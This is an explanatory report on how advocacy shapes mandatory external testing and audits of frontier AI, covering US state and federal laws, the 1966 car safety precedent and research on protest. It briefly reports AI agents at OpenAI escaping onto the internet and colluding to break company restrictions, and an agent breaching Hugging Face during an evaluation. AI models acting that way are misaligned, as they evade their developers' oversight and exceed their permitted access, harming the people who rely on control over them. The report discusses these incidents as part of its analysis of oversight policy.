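# How organised advocacy shapes mandatory external testing of frontier AI

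## What mandatory external testing is and where it exists

Mandatory external testing of frontier AI means that the law requires companies building the most capable AI models to let outsiders check the models or the companies' own safety work. Governments have long required outside checks on ships and medicines, and since 2024 campaigners have pressed for comparable checks on the largest AI developers.

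By December 2026, policymakers, industry leaders and advocates had called for independent assessment of AI, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). OpenAI had backed a federal measure that would require independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic had written its own federal bill with a role for outside evaluators, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI under which the companies would work with an "independent external auditor", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

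Yet hardly any developer had an enforceable duty to accept an outside check. The accord is voluntary (Trump called it "morally binding"). No American frontier AI law in force in December 2026 required companies to undergo an audit. California and New York require only disclosure, and Illinois's audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028.

Many people endorse external testing but few companies have to do it, partly because the term covers very different things. It can mean that a company hires a firm to confirm that it followed its own manual, or that a company must give an unreleased model to a government agency and wait for permission to sell it. Someone can sincerely support the first and oppose the second.

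### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators needed a definition that a court could apply, so they based it on computing power. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model, and it counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figures. Operations are easy to count, but they don't measure what a model can do.

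The revenue threshold also leaves a gap, because a laboratory with rich investors and nothing yet on sale can train a frontier model without counting as "large". The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, therefore considers spending as well. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer would count as large with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months, and as very large at $5 billion and $10 billion respectively. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, puts the top tier at roughly five companies. A laboratory with no revenue would still escape the audit, though it would have to file the basic reports.

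An evaluation is a test of the model itself. In 2026, OpenAI ran one that prompted its models to pursue advanced exploitation, meaning attacks on computer systems. Such a test is meant to show how far a model can get before someone with bad intentions finds out. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that in this case an autonomous agent built on the models breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Because OpenAI ran the evaluation itself, it was not external testing, which is done by people the developer does not employ.

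An audit checks whether a company does what a rule, or its own published policy, requires. If a developer's policy commits it to reviewing a model's risk assessment before each release, an auditor under the Illinois law would get the unredacted documents, check whether that review took place before the latest release, and sign a report describing any material deviation and the company's reason for it. The law doesn't require the auditor to test the model, so a company with a lax policy can pass an audit even if its model is dangerous. Evaluations test the model itself, and a company can pass one while ignoring its own policy.

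The published policy in that example is a safety framework, a developer's own document on how it measures and limits catastrophic risk. Under the Illinois and New York texts, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion in property damage, and the model contributed in one of the listed ways. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade the control of its developer or user. Biased hiring decisions and harm to children who use chatbots are outside the definition, however serious, so a duty built on it does not cover them.

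External testing here covers both evaluations and audits by outsiders. Organised advocacy means sustained, coordinated work by groups to get a rule adopted, changed or stopped. It includes lobbying by companies against a testing clause as well as work by campaigners who want one.

### A scale of five steps

Proposals differ most in how much power they give the outsider, and a rough scale helps to keep them apart.

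1. Voluntary promise. The company undertakes to accept outside checks, and nobody can penalise it for stopping.
2. Duty to disclose. The law requires the company to publish its safety framework and to report how far outsiders took part in testing. It does not require an independent audit.
3. Audit against the company's own framework. An outsider must check whether the company did what it had undertaken to do.
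4. Assessment against a standard set by others. An outsider must judge whether the safeguards are good enough, by a yardstick that the company did not write.
5. Approval required before release. The company may not release a model until a public authority has examined it and cleared it.

The White House accord is a voluntary promise. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadline makes a broken promise easier to spot but does not make the promise enforceable. Trump's executive order of 2 June also relies on voluntary participation. It directs agencies to develop a framework for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and it expressly does not authorise mandatory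 licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains.

New York's law requires a large developer to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing a new model. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. But the state can also seek a penalty from a developer that fails to comply with its own framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a company that writes outside testing into its framework makes that commitment enforceable. The weak point is that the company can remove the commitment if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

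Some analysts would start with disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency suits a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That worry about prescriptive rules is reasonable, but it applies less to an audit, which can let the company set its own rules and check only that it follows them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that with an audit, regulators no longer rely solely on documents that the developer wrote about itself.

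The Illinois law requires an auditor to check whether a company complies with its own framework and with the law's publishing duties, and to assess the company's internal controls. Because the auditor mostly applies rules that the company wrote, a developer that promises little can pass easily, while a more ambitious one runs more risk of a bad report. This gives companies some reason to write vaguer frameworks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a similar yearly audit of large developers, but the bill would also have a new Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements for every framework. The audit would come close to an assessment against an outside standard if those requirements were demanding, but would differ little from the Illinois audit if they were thin.

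The same bill goes further for very large developers, requiring each to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers. It would judge whether the company's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The company did not write this standard, but the wording is imprecise. For example, people could disagree about how much faster medical research would have to become to outweigh a small chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. The bill leaves most of that judgement to the applicants for a licence, who would propose their own benchmarks and methods, and to the Under Secretary, who would have to find each plan adequate. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified fell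 short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice.

The American AI Security Act, which Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, proposes government approval before release. Developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release, along with information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30 more, and release would generally depend on the developer carrying out its recommendations. If the government fails to finish the review in time, the developer may go ahead, so an understaffed agency would approve models by default. MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer argues for using the government because outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it.

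Emergency powers are separate from mandatory testing, although people often discuss them together and a law can contain either or both. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown after an incident. Such powers can be used only after someone has noticed a danger, and they don't by themselves require anyone to look for one. A testing duty does require this, but it may not give anyone the power to suspend or shut down a model.

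The scale ranks duties by strength, but a stronger duty is not always better. It also leaves out how many companies a law covers, the penalty for a breach and who pays the tester. Much depends on whether anyone can do the testing well. The Center for Democracy and Technology expects outside assessment to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that a company lacks, but warns that evaluations which reliably measure what assessors want to know remain notoriously hard to build. This difficulty matters more for duties higher on the scale. A poor evaluation in a disclosure report misleads readers, but when release depends on the result, it can hold back a harmless model or clear a dangerous one.

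### Where the law stood in December 2026

| Where | Instrument | Role of outsiders | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) | Disclosure only, no audit duty | 2 | Enacted |
| New York | RAISE Act, as amended | Developer reports how far evaluators took part | 2 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | AI Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Yearly independent audit | 3 | Enacted; audits from 1 January 2028 |
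| European Union | AI Act | Mainly assessment and disclosure by the developer, on Cooley's reading | 2 | Enacted |
| US federal | White House accord | External auditor | 1 | Signed September 2026; voluntary |
| US federal | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Yearly audit; licensed verifier for the very largest | 3 and 4 | Introduced; under revision |
| US federal | Anthropic's draft bill | Regular review by registered evaluators | 3 or 4, depending on the standard they apply | Private draft |
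| US federal | American AI Security Act | NSA review before release | 5 | Introduced; in committee |

A Massachusetts proposal has not become law. The three existing state laws share one template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, and the Illinois audit is the main departure from it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the template as the basis of a de facto national standard and calls the approach "reverse federalism".

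Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, correctly say that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit. But they list a 100-person harm threshold and a $100 million computing-cost test for New York, and neither is in the amended text. New York's harm threshold in that text is more than 50 people, the same as in Illinois.

Federal law could also change the state entries. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would override state law on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier models. An outline that Trahan released on 19 November proposes overriding only weaker state rules, which would set a federal minimum, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed.

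### Who takes part

Campaign groups put public pressure on politicians and companies. In November, the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog nonprofit, urged Democrats to call technology chief executives to hearings and to advance AI legislation, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Policy nonprofits focus more on what bills say. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, praised the same bill's "strong auditing provisions" but asked for further improvements.

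Developers would bear the duty, and they also help to write it, as Anthropic's draft shows. Trade associations lobby for companies as a group, so a member can resist a clause without doing so in its own name. Evaluators and auditors do the checking, and a legal duty would create much of their market. The FRONTIER Act evidently treats this as a risk, since the bill would require the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to report every year on whether the verifiers remain independent of the AI industry.

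Legislators decide what the clause requires and whom it covers, but whether it deters breaches depends on the very few officials who can enforce it. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois law, and New York's law gives private citizens no right to sue. A campaign group that believes a developer has breached either law can complain to the state's Attorney General, but then has to wait for that office to act.

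## Choosing what to demand

An Attorney General can enforce only what the law requires, and legislators often start from what campaigners asked for. A demand for safety standards is different from a demand for outside testing, though the two sound similar. A legislature can grant the first in full and still leave every company to check its own products, as the US Congress did with cars in 1966.

### The car safety campaign

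In the early 1960s, the US government set safety rules for trains, aircraft and ships but left cars to the states. More than half the states had no vehicle inspection law, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022). About 49,000 people died in American road accidents in 1965, and carmakers blamed drivers and bad roads.

Abraham Ribicoff, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, opened hearings on the subject in March 1965. His subcommittee took on an unpaid consultant, Ralph Nader, a lawyer who was writing a book about carmakers' resistance to safety features. *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out that November, and few people noticed it at first. Nader argued that cars were more dangerous than they needed to be and that a federal agency should regulate the industry. He devoted a chapter to the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors (GM) car whose rear suspension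 he thought was badly engineered.

GM did notice. More than 100 people had already sued over the Corvair, and the company's law firm paid $6,700 to hire a private detective, Vincent Gillen. According to Time's *The Spies Who Were Caught Cold*, Gillen told his agents to look into Nader's politics, friends, drinking and sex life. Pretending to vet Nader for a job, they contacted almost 60 of his friends and relatives. They also followed him into a Senate office building, where guards threw them out. GM insisted that the inquiry was routine and meant to establish whether Nader represented people suing over the Corvair, as Greg Daugherty recounts for the History Channel.

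On 22 March 1966, GM's president, James Roche, apologised to the subcommittee and said he had not known about the investigation. The scandal made the book a bestseller and probably helped the legislation. But by then Ribicoff had been holding hearings for a year, and President Johnson had asked Congress for a traffic safety law on 2 March, as the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress notes. Ribicoff thought the administration's bill was too slow, because it would have required no new safety features before the 1970 models. Congress passed a much stricter version, by 76 votes to 0 in the Senate and 365 to 0 in the House, and Johnson signed it on 9 September.

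Nader's most famous example, the Corvair, did not hold up well. The new regulator tested the 1963 model and reported in 1972 that it handled at least as well as some similar cars. But Nader had asked for rules on all cars, and by then the law covered every make.

### What Congress granted

The U.S. *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* required the Secretary of Commerce to set safety standards in objective terms, the first of them by 31 January 1967. The Act banned the sale of new cars that failed to meet a standard. Officials could enter factories and inspect records, and makers had to tell buyers about safety defects. The penalty for a breach was up to $1,000 per vehicle, but the total for a related series of breaches was capped at $400,000, so at the maximum rate a large maker would reach the limit after 400 cars.

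The car industry took the standards seriously enough to fight them. According to *Auto Safety*, a page by the Cry Wolf Project, which supports regulation, Henry Ford II called many of the early ones "unreasonable, arbitrary and technically unfeasible" and warned that his company might have to close.

Yet the Act relies on self-certification. The maker attaches a permanent label to each vehicle certifying that it meets the standards, and no one outside the company has to test the car before it goes on sale. A false label is a breach only if the maker, using due care, had reason to know it was false.

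Cars did get outside testing, but only after they went on sale. Since 1968, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and its predecessor have picked some vehicles each year, bought them from dealers and sent them to independent laboratories under contract, according to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*. If a vehicle fails, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. But the Act gave officials the power to inspect without setting a minimum number of tests, so the amount of outside testing depends on the regulator's budget and priorities.

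### Self-certification and type approval

In the European Union, an authority must approve a vehicle model before its maker can sell it, a system called type approval. During trade talks with the US, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) and its partners argued that only full compliance with type approval could guarantee safety on European roads, according to ETSC's *EU–US trade agreement moves forward as safety groups urge vigilance*.

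American officials and carmakers defend their system of self-certification. In *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment*, the regulator NHTSA argues that the system cuts the cost and delay of government testing, so new safety technology reaches buyers sooner. The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US carmakers, calls it "trust-but verify" and argues that carmakers build in a wide margin because they are responsible if a car later fails.

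It is hard to tell which system works better. In the US, deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 5.5 in 1966 to 1.08 in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, credits the law with saving more than 3.5 million lives, apparently by attributing the whole fall to it. NHTSA estimates that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them by seat belts. Belts saved about 800 lives a year until many states let police fine people for not wearing them, and about 6,000 a year afterwards, so much of even the lower estimate depends on state seat-belt laws.

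The legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst give the 1966 Act even less credit, concluding in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that much of the fall in death rates would have happened anyway. They found that after heavy defeats in court, the regulator largely stopped forcing new technology on carmakers and turned to recalls, which have had no demonstrable effect on safety overall. When it returned to making rules, it mostly required equipment that carmakers were already installing.

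Comparisons of European and American cars don't show whether it matters who certifies a car, either. In *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles*, Flannagan, Bálint and Klinich estimated that European cars probably protect people better in front and side crashes and American cars better in rollovers. For a typical set of European rollovers, their models predicted a 10.3% risk of serious or fatal injury in EU vehicles and 6.7% in US ones, with wide uncertainty. IEEE Spectrum points out that the researchers could not be sure that safety standards caused the differences. Even if standards did, that would not show whether the choice of certifier had any effect.

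Campaigners for European rules cite larger numbers. Transport & Environment's *Accepting US car standards would risk European lives* contrasts a 36% fall in EU road deaths since 2010 with a 30% rise in the US. But road deaths also depend on speeds, road design and how much people drive. The group also describes a weakness in type approval itself. Its *EU cave in on vehicle trade rules will cost European lives* reports that German and Dutch authorities let in large American pick-ups through an individual approval route meant for niche vehicles.

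The car evidence therefore doesn't show that approval before sale saves more lives. It shows that self-certification relies on someone being able to find and fix faults after the sale. That works imperfectly even for cars, since owners had only 49% of vehicles repaired in recalls of more than a million vehicles between 2013 and 2015. It would work worse for an AI model whose weights people had downloaded, because the developer could not get the copies back.

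### What people demand for AI

Supporters of government testing with a power to block release argue that a finding is little use if nobody can act on it. In May, when the White House was considering vetting new models, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) objected that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that the companies under review should not help design it. A government agency can also see classified information and has less reason than a contractor to please a developer. The agency may still be slow or understaffed, and a campaign can check for this by tracking missed deadlines and models that go on sale without a completed review.

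A power to block does not by itself put outsiders in charge of the tests, so campaigners who want that have to ask for it as well. In drug regulation, which Hatheway cites as a precedent, companies run their own clinical trials under the regulator's rules, and the regulator judges the results.

The main argument for licensed private assessors, which the FRONTIER Act would require for the largest developers, is that government may not have enough people who can do the work. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the laboratories that build them. A private body can pay more than a government agency, and several bodies can try different methods. But Hatheway would prefer a network of institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing power and funding from outside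 the industry. A law that only required assessment would not fund such a network.

Requiring an audit of the company's own framework is a smaller demand, and the best argument for it is that legislators will pass it. The Illinois audit bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Shaw Local's news service that the bill was a practical decision to pursue incremental progress. He also worried that such modest requirements could become the long-term norm, which would happen if later bills copied the Illinois audit without adding to it.

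People who prefer disclosure alone mostly value speed and uniformity. Jeremy Kudon, head of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, complained that the audit broke with a plan for three states to follow the same framework in the first year of such laws. Disclosure also lets legislators learn what companies do before writing a test into law. But it creates no outside tester, and a company may fully comply by publishing a confident account of weak safeguards.

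Other campaigners think all of this is too weak and want development to stop. PauseAI, which began in 2023, calls for a pause in frontier development, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, individuals who tried to evade the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison.

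The case for a halt rests on timing. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet in July and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and how OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. A test before public release would have come too late, because the agents were already running inside the company. If one such failure could be irreversible, a test that catches most dangerous models is not enough. For this reason, the call that Hardin (2026) announced for the Future of Life Institute seeks to prohibit superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable. One signatory argues in a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, that governments should prevent superintelligence outright and not wait for industry to show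 restraint.

However, a halt also needs a tester, because someone has to decide when it can end. Sanders and Casar would have their agency monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage, but they do not specify whether its staff would run tests or read the developers' results. The slogan in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, "Freeze AI Now", is vaguer still, with no tester and no condition for ending the freeze. The timetable in Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* puts federal legislation in 2029 and binding rules by 1 January 2030. The slogan may attract more people than a proposal about auditors would, but it leaves legislators to choose the remedy.

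Many groups see the two demands as compatible. Public Citizen and Humans in Control were partners in Irreplaceable's walkout on 20 October, and both had signed a letter in September asking the Senate for mandatory testing.

### The case against a mandate

Opponents of mandatory testing point out that nobody has settled what a safe model is. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, told Illinois senators that the audit would make private actors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. John Curran, the Illinois Senate's Republican leader, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor.

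Legislators answered Curran with amendments that set out who may audit, what an audit must include and how auditors protect trade secrets. They also moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. TechNet was not satisfied, but its objection is weaker against this audit than against others. Checking whether a company carried out a promised review takes little subjective judgement, far less than deciding whether catastrophic risk is "acceptable".

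Supporters can also reply that standards may come after a legal duty, as they did with cars. But the 1966 Act required officials to base the first car standards on existing ones, which the Society of Automotive Engineers had been writing for decades. AI has no comparable set of standards, so assessors may not be able to give a verdict on safety if a mandate requires one straight away.

Cost is another complaint. Kudon called audits an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. But the Illinois duty applies only above $500 million in revenue, which excludes any firm that can't afford a lawyer. Kudon countered that $500 million is "not that much money" as the industry grows, and that smaller companies building on open-source models could fall under the definition of a frontier model. He is right that a fixed threshold will catch more firms over time, but legislators could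 raise it.

A mandate might also protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. The conservative newsletter amuse argues that if only three firms qualified to inspect bridges and every appointment took nine months, the shortage would have the same effect as a ban. A company with $5 billion in revenue can keep an assessor on retainer and wait out the delay, while a laboratory of 12 engineers cannot. Vice President Vance said in September that he was uneasy that frontier companies were the ones asking for rules.

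The Illinois bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered the worry about a shortage of assessors by pointing to a growing number of small specialist firms and to the large international accounting firms, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. That answer is reasonable for compliance audits but less convincing for tests of the model itself, since an accounting firm may have nobody who can judge whether a model could help to build a weapon. The 12-engineer laboratory is a poor example, though, because, as amuse acknowledges, the FRONTIER Act would require licensed assessors only for very large developers. A challenger would face the risk later, if it grew large enough to need an assessor and found them all busy. amuse suggests publishing waiting times and letting developers take valid evidence from one assessor to another.

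Some opponents distrust the assessors. One of them, amuse, thinks that Congress is paying too little attention to who the gatekeepers would be, and warns that they might treat one laboratory's methods as the only responsible way to work. If an assessor fails a model without giving reasons, a court or a rival has nothing to examine. Hatheway worries instead that assessors are too close to industry, noting that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, receives computing credits from laboratories it works with. Requiring assessors to give written reasons and disclose conflicts of interest would partly answer both objections. It is harder to settle whether an assessor can be reliable at all when the developer pays it.

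Finally, a mandate can delay useful products, which is NHTSA's argument for self-certification. Hatheway replies that people adopt technology when they trust it, and cites a survey in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI. But the survey doesn't show that outside testing would make them less wary. A better reply is that how much a mandate delays products depends on its design. A yearly audit need not hold up any release, while a review before each release might hold up all of them.

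### A worked example

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders and members of the US Senate about a federal AI law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter, whose signatories range from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. They make three main requests, only one of which would create an outside tester.

Their most prominent request is that the government, not AI companies, set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. They call this a "minimum requirement". Congress granted something close to this in 1966, and a senator could meet the request with a bill under which officials write the standards and each developer certifies its own models.

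The signatories then ask for independent evaluations, writing that "auditing of AI models must be both mandatory and conducted independently". This would require an independent tester and rule out the voluntary White House accord as a substitute. But the signatories do not say who would choose the tester or what would happen to a model that failed, and they do not ask for a power to block release. They also use "evaluation" and "auditing" almost interchangeably, so a senator could offer an Illinois-style audit of a company's compliance and say the request had been met, although the signatories could fairly answer that they had asked for audits of models.

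The letter's call for more examination of models "before they are deployed, both internally and externally" is ambiguous. It could mean that both insiders and outsiders should examine a model before release. It could also mean that the examination should come before the company itself uses the model. The second demand is much stronger, and it is the only one that addresses agents escaping inside a laboratory.

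The remaining request is for a federal floor that leaves states free to go further. A floor would not create a tester, but it would protect the Illinois audit from a weaker federal law. The 1966 Act, by contrast, let states keep a standard on the same aspect of a car's performance only if it was identical to the federal one. The Levin Center wrongly describes this requirement as "identical or stronger".

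The letter ends by calling all of these safeguards the minimum. Even so, a senator who wanted to grant as little as possible could accept the standards and the floor, cite the words "minimum requirement", and drop the audit. The signatories could have made this harder by mentioning the tester in the same sentence as the standards.

### Signs that a demand is too vague

Advocates can check a demand by asking whether a developer could meet it without giving outside testers access. If so, the demand will not produce external testing, even if it is strongly worded.

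The word "standards" often fails this check. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, two other members of Congress introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish standards and guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams reports that the guidelines would be voluntary. A campaign that had asked only for federal standards would have trouble explaining why this bill did not meet its demand.

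A demand for "independent oversight" can be just as empty. The declaration in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* asks for it and adds that overseers need "genuine authority to understand, prohibit, and override", which is more detail than most slogans offer. But it doesn't specify who would hold that authority or any penalty for ignoring it. The oversight requirement would apply to highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious", so a developer could avoid it by claiming that its own system was obviously controllable.

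A demand is also risky if it has no clear end point. At a London march that Pause AI UK organised, one protester called for a moratorium on training larger systems until people can do it safely, according to Yeni Safak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. If the demand doesn't name who decides what is safe, the developers could declare the condition met.

Advocates can also demand third-party testing without asking for a law that requires it. According to Senator Wiener's office, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws called on AI companies in September to make an agreement with one another that third parties would verify. They presented it as a way to act quickly while governments caught up, not as a replacement for law. Companies could sign such an agreement and later send the verifiers away, and no Attorney General could object unless a law required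 their presence.

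## Building pressure: which kinds of campaign move legislators

Legislators need a reason to take up even a well-drafted demand, and the companies that would pay for a safety rule usually give them reasons not to. The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When many people would each gain a little from a policy and a few firms would each lose a lot, the firms tend to win because they organise and the others don't.

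### Why safety rules are hard to win

Suppose a testing law would cost five companies $10 million a year each, and the reduced risk would be worth $2 a year to each of 100 million adults. The public would gain $200 million a year and the companies would lose $50 million, so the law looks worth passing. But few people would spend an evening reading a bill for $2, while each company could spend almost $10 million a year fighting it and still save money if the bill failed. Legislators would hear from the companies' lobbyists and from almost no one else.

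An organisation can change this quite cheaply. If one adult in 1,000 gives it $20 a year, it has $2 million, enough for perhaps ten staff to read every draft, meet committee members and tell voters how their representatives voted. The companies can still outspend it many times over, but legislators now hear from both sides. But each donor pays $20 for a benefit worth $2, and would get that benefit anyway if other people paid. Olson concluded that large groups rarely organise unless members get something extra for joining or someone cares enough to pay most of the bill.

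In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson used the term "entrepreneurial politics" for rules that benefit the public at the expense of a few firms. He thought such rules pass when a skilled advocate, often helped by a scandal, takes up the cause of people who have not organised themselves, as Ralph Nader did for car buyers.

Frontier AI only partly fits the pattern. A testing law would put costs on a handful of firms, but those firms disagree about it, and Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that campaigns for stricter rules. The benefit of testing is also harder to picture than that of a seat belt. Waging Nonviolence (2025) argues that AI's risks often feel too abstract or distant for people to connect with, and that people were more infatuated with AI than afraid of it.

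### What protests do to votes

Comparing the number of protesters with the number of laws proves little, because anger about an issue can produce both. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by using rainfall. The Tea Party, a new conservative movement, held more than 500 rallies on US tax day, 15 April 2009. The study compared places with similar chances of rain that day, some of which stayed dry while others got at least a tenth of an inch. Rain kept people at home but had nothing to do with their politics, so any later difference between wet and dry places probably came from the size of the rallies.

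Dry weather on the day of the Tea Party rallies allowed more people to attend, and it raised the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 House elections by about 1.6 percentage points. Each extra protester brought in about 12 extra Republican votes. In a survey 18 months after the rallies, strong support for the Tea Party averaged only 12%, but it was about 6 percentage points higher in districts where the day had been dry than in those where it had rained.

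Sitting members of Congress changed their behaviour too. The American Conservative Union scores members from 0 to 100 on selected House votes. Members from districts where the weather was dry for the rally scored 1.9 to 2.8 points higher in 2009 and 3.2 to 4.3 points higher in 2010. The score covers 24 votes, so each is worth about 4 points. Good weather for a rally therefore shifted roughly one vote per member in 2010 and less than one in 2009.

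These estimates are uncertain, and the national effect would be much smaller at the low end of their range. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge that rain may also have affected press coverage directly. They think the rallies worked mainly because people who met there formed local groups, which recruited and raised money until the election. A campaign that holds a march and never contacts the marchers again would miss most of this effect.

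The result applies only partly to AI testing. Tea Party supporters could vote Republican, and a member who wanted to please them could vote further to the right. A member whose constituents worry about AI has no such obvious direction, because backing an audit, a limit on data centres or a law on children's chatbots might each satisfy the protesters. Protest can make a member want to do something about AI, but it is unlikely to determine which measure they vote for.

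How protesters behave also matters. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests of the 1960s by comparing similar counties with and without a protest within 100 miles in the two years before a presidential election. In mostly white counties, nonviolent protests raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.6 points and violent ones lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points. Wasow also used rainfall, much as the Tea Party researchers did, to estimate the effect of violent protests in the week after Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968, and put the loss at 5.6 to 7.9 points. News coverage seems to explain much of the difference, since peaceful protests brought headlines about civil rights and violent ones brought headlines about riots.

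Ryan Enos, another political scientist, urges caution about applying this today. He told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial attitudes were very different in the 1960s and that the destruction then was far greater than anything recent. The finding about headlines is the most likely to hold for AI, because reporters who write about protesters' conduct have less room to cover their demands.

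Radical groups can still help moderate ones, at least in surveys. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments in which 2,772 participants read about animal rights or climate groups. Participants supported a moderate group more when the same movement also contained a group that used tactics such as property destruction, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect. The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that peaceful marches for an AI freeze would make an audit look modest. They also measured what people said just after reading a description, which is very different from measuring how senators vote.

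Broader research is not very encouraging for campaigners. Gilens and Page concluded in 2014 that average citizens and mass-based interest groups have little or no independent influence on US policy. Burstein and Linton, reviewing journal articles in 2002, found that parties, interest groups and movement organisations directly affected policy no more than about half the time. Stephan and Chenoweth found in 2008 that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%, but most of those campaigns were trying to bring down a government or end an occupation, so their success rate is weak evidence of how a campaign for an audit clause would fare.

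### The nuclear freeze

In 1980, Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT, published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". She proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. According to The Nation's *Freeze AI!*, a sympathetic history, she saw the demand's simplicity as a strength. She thought most people avoided campaigns against single weapons because these involved technical arguments and asked only one side to give something up.

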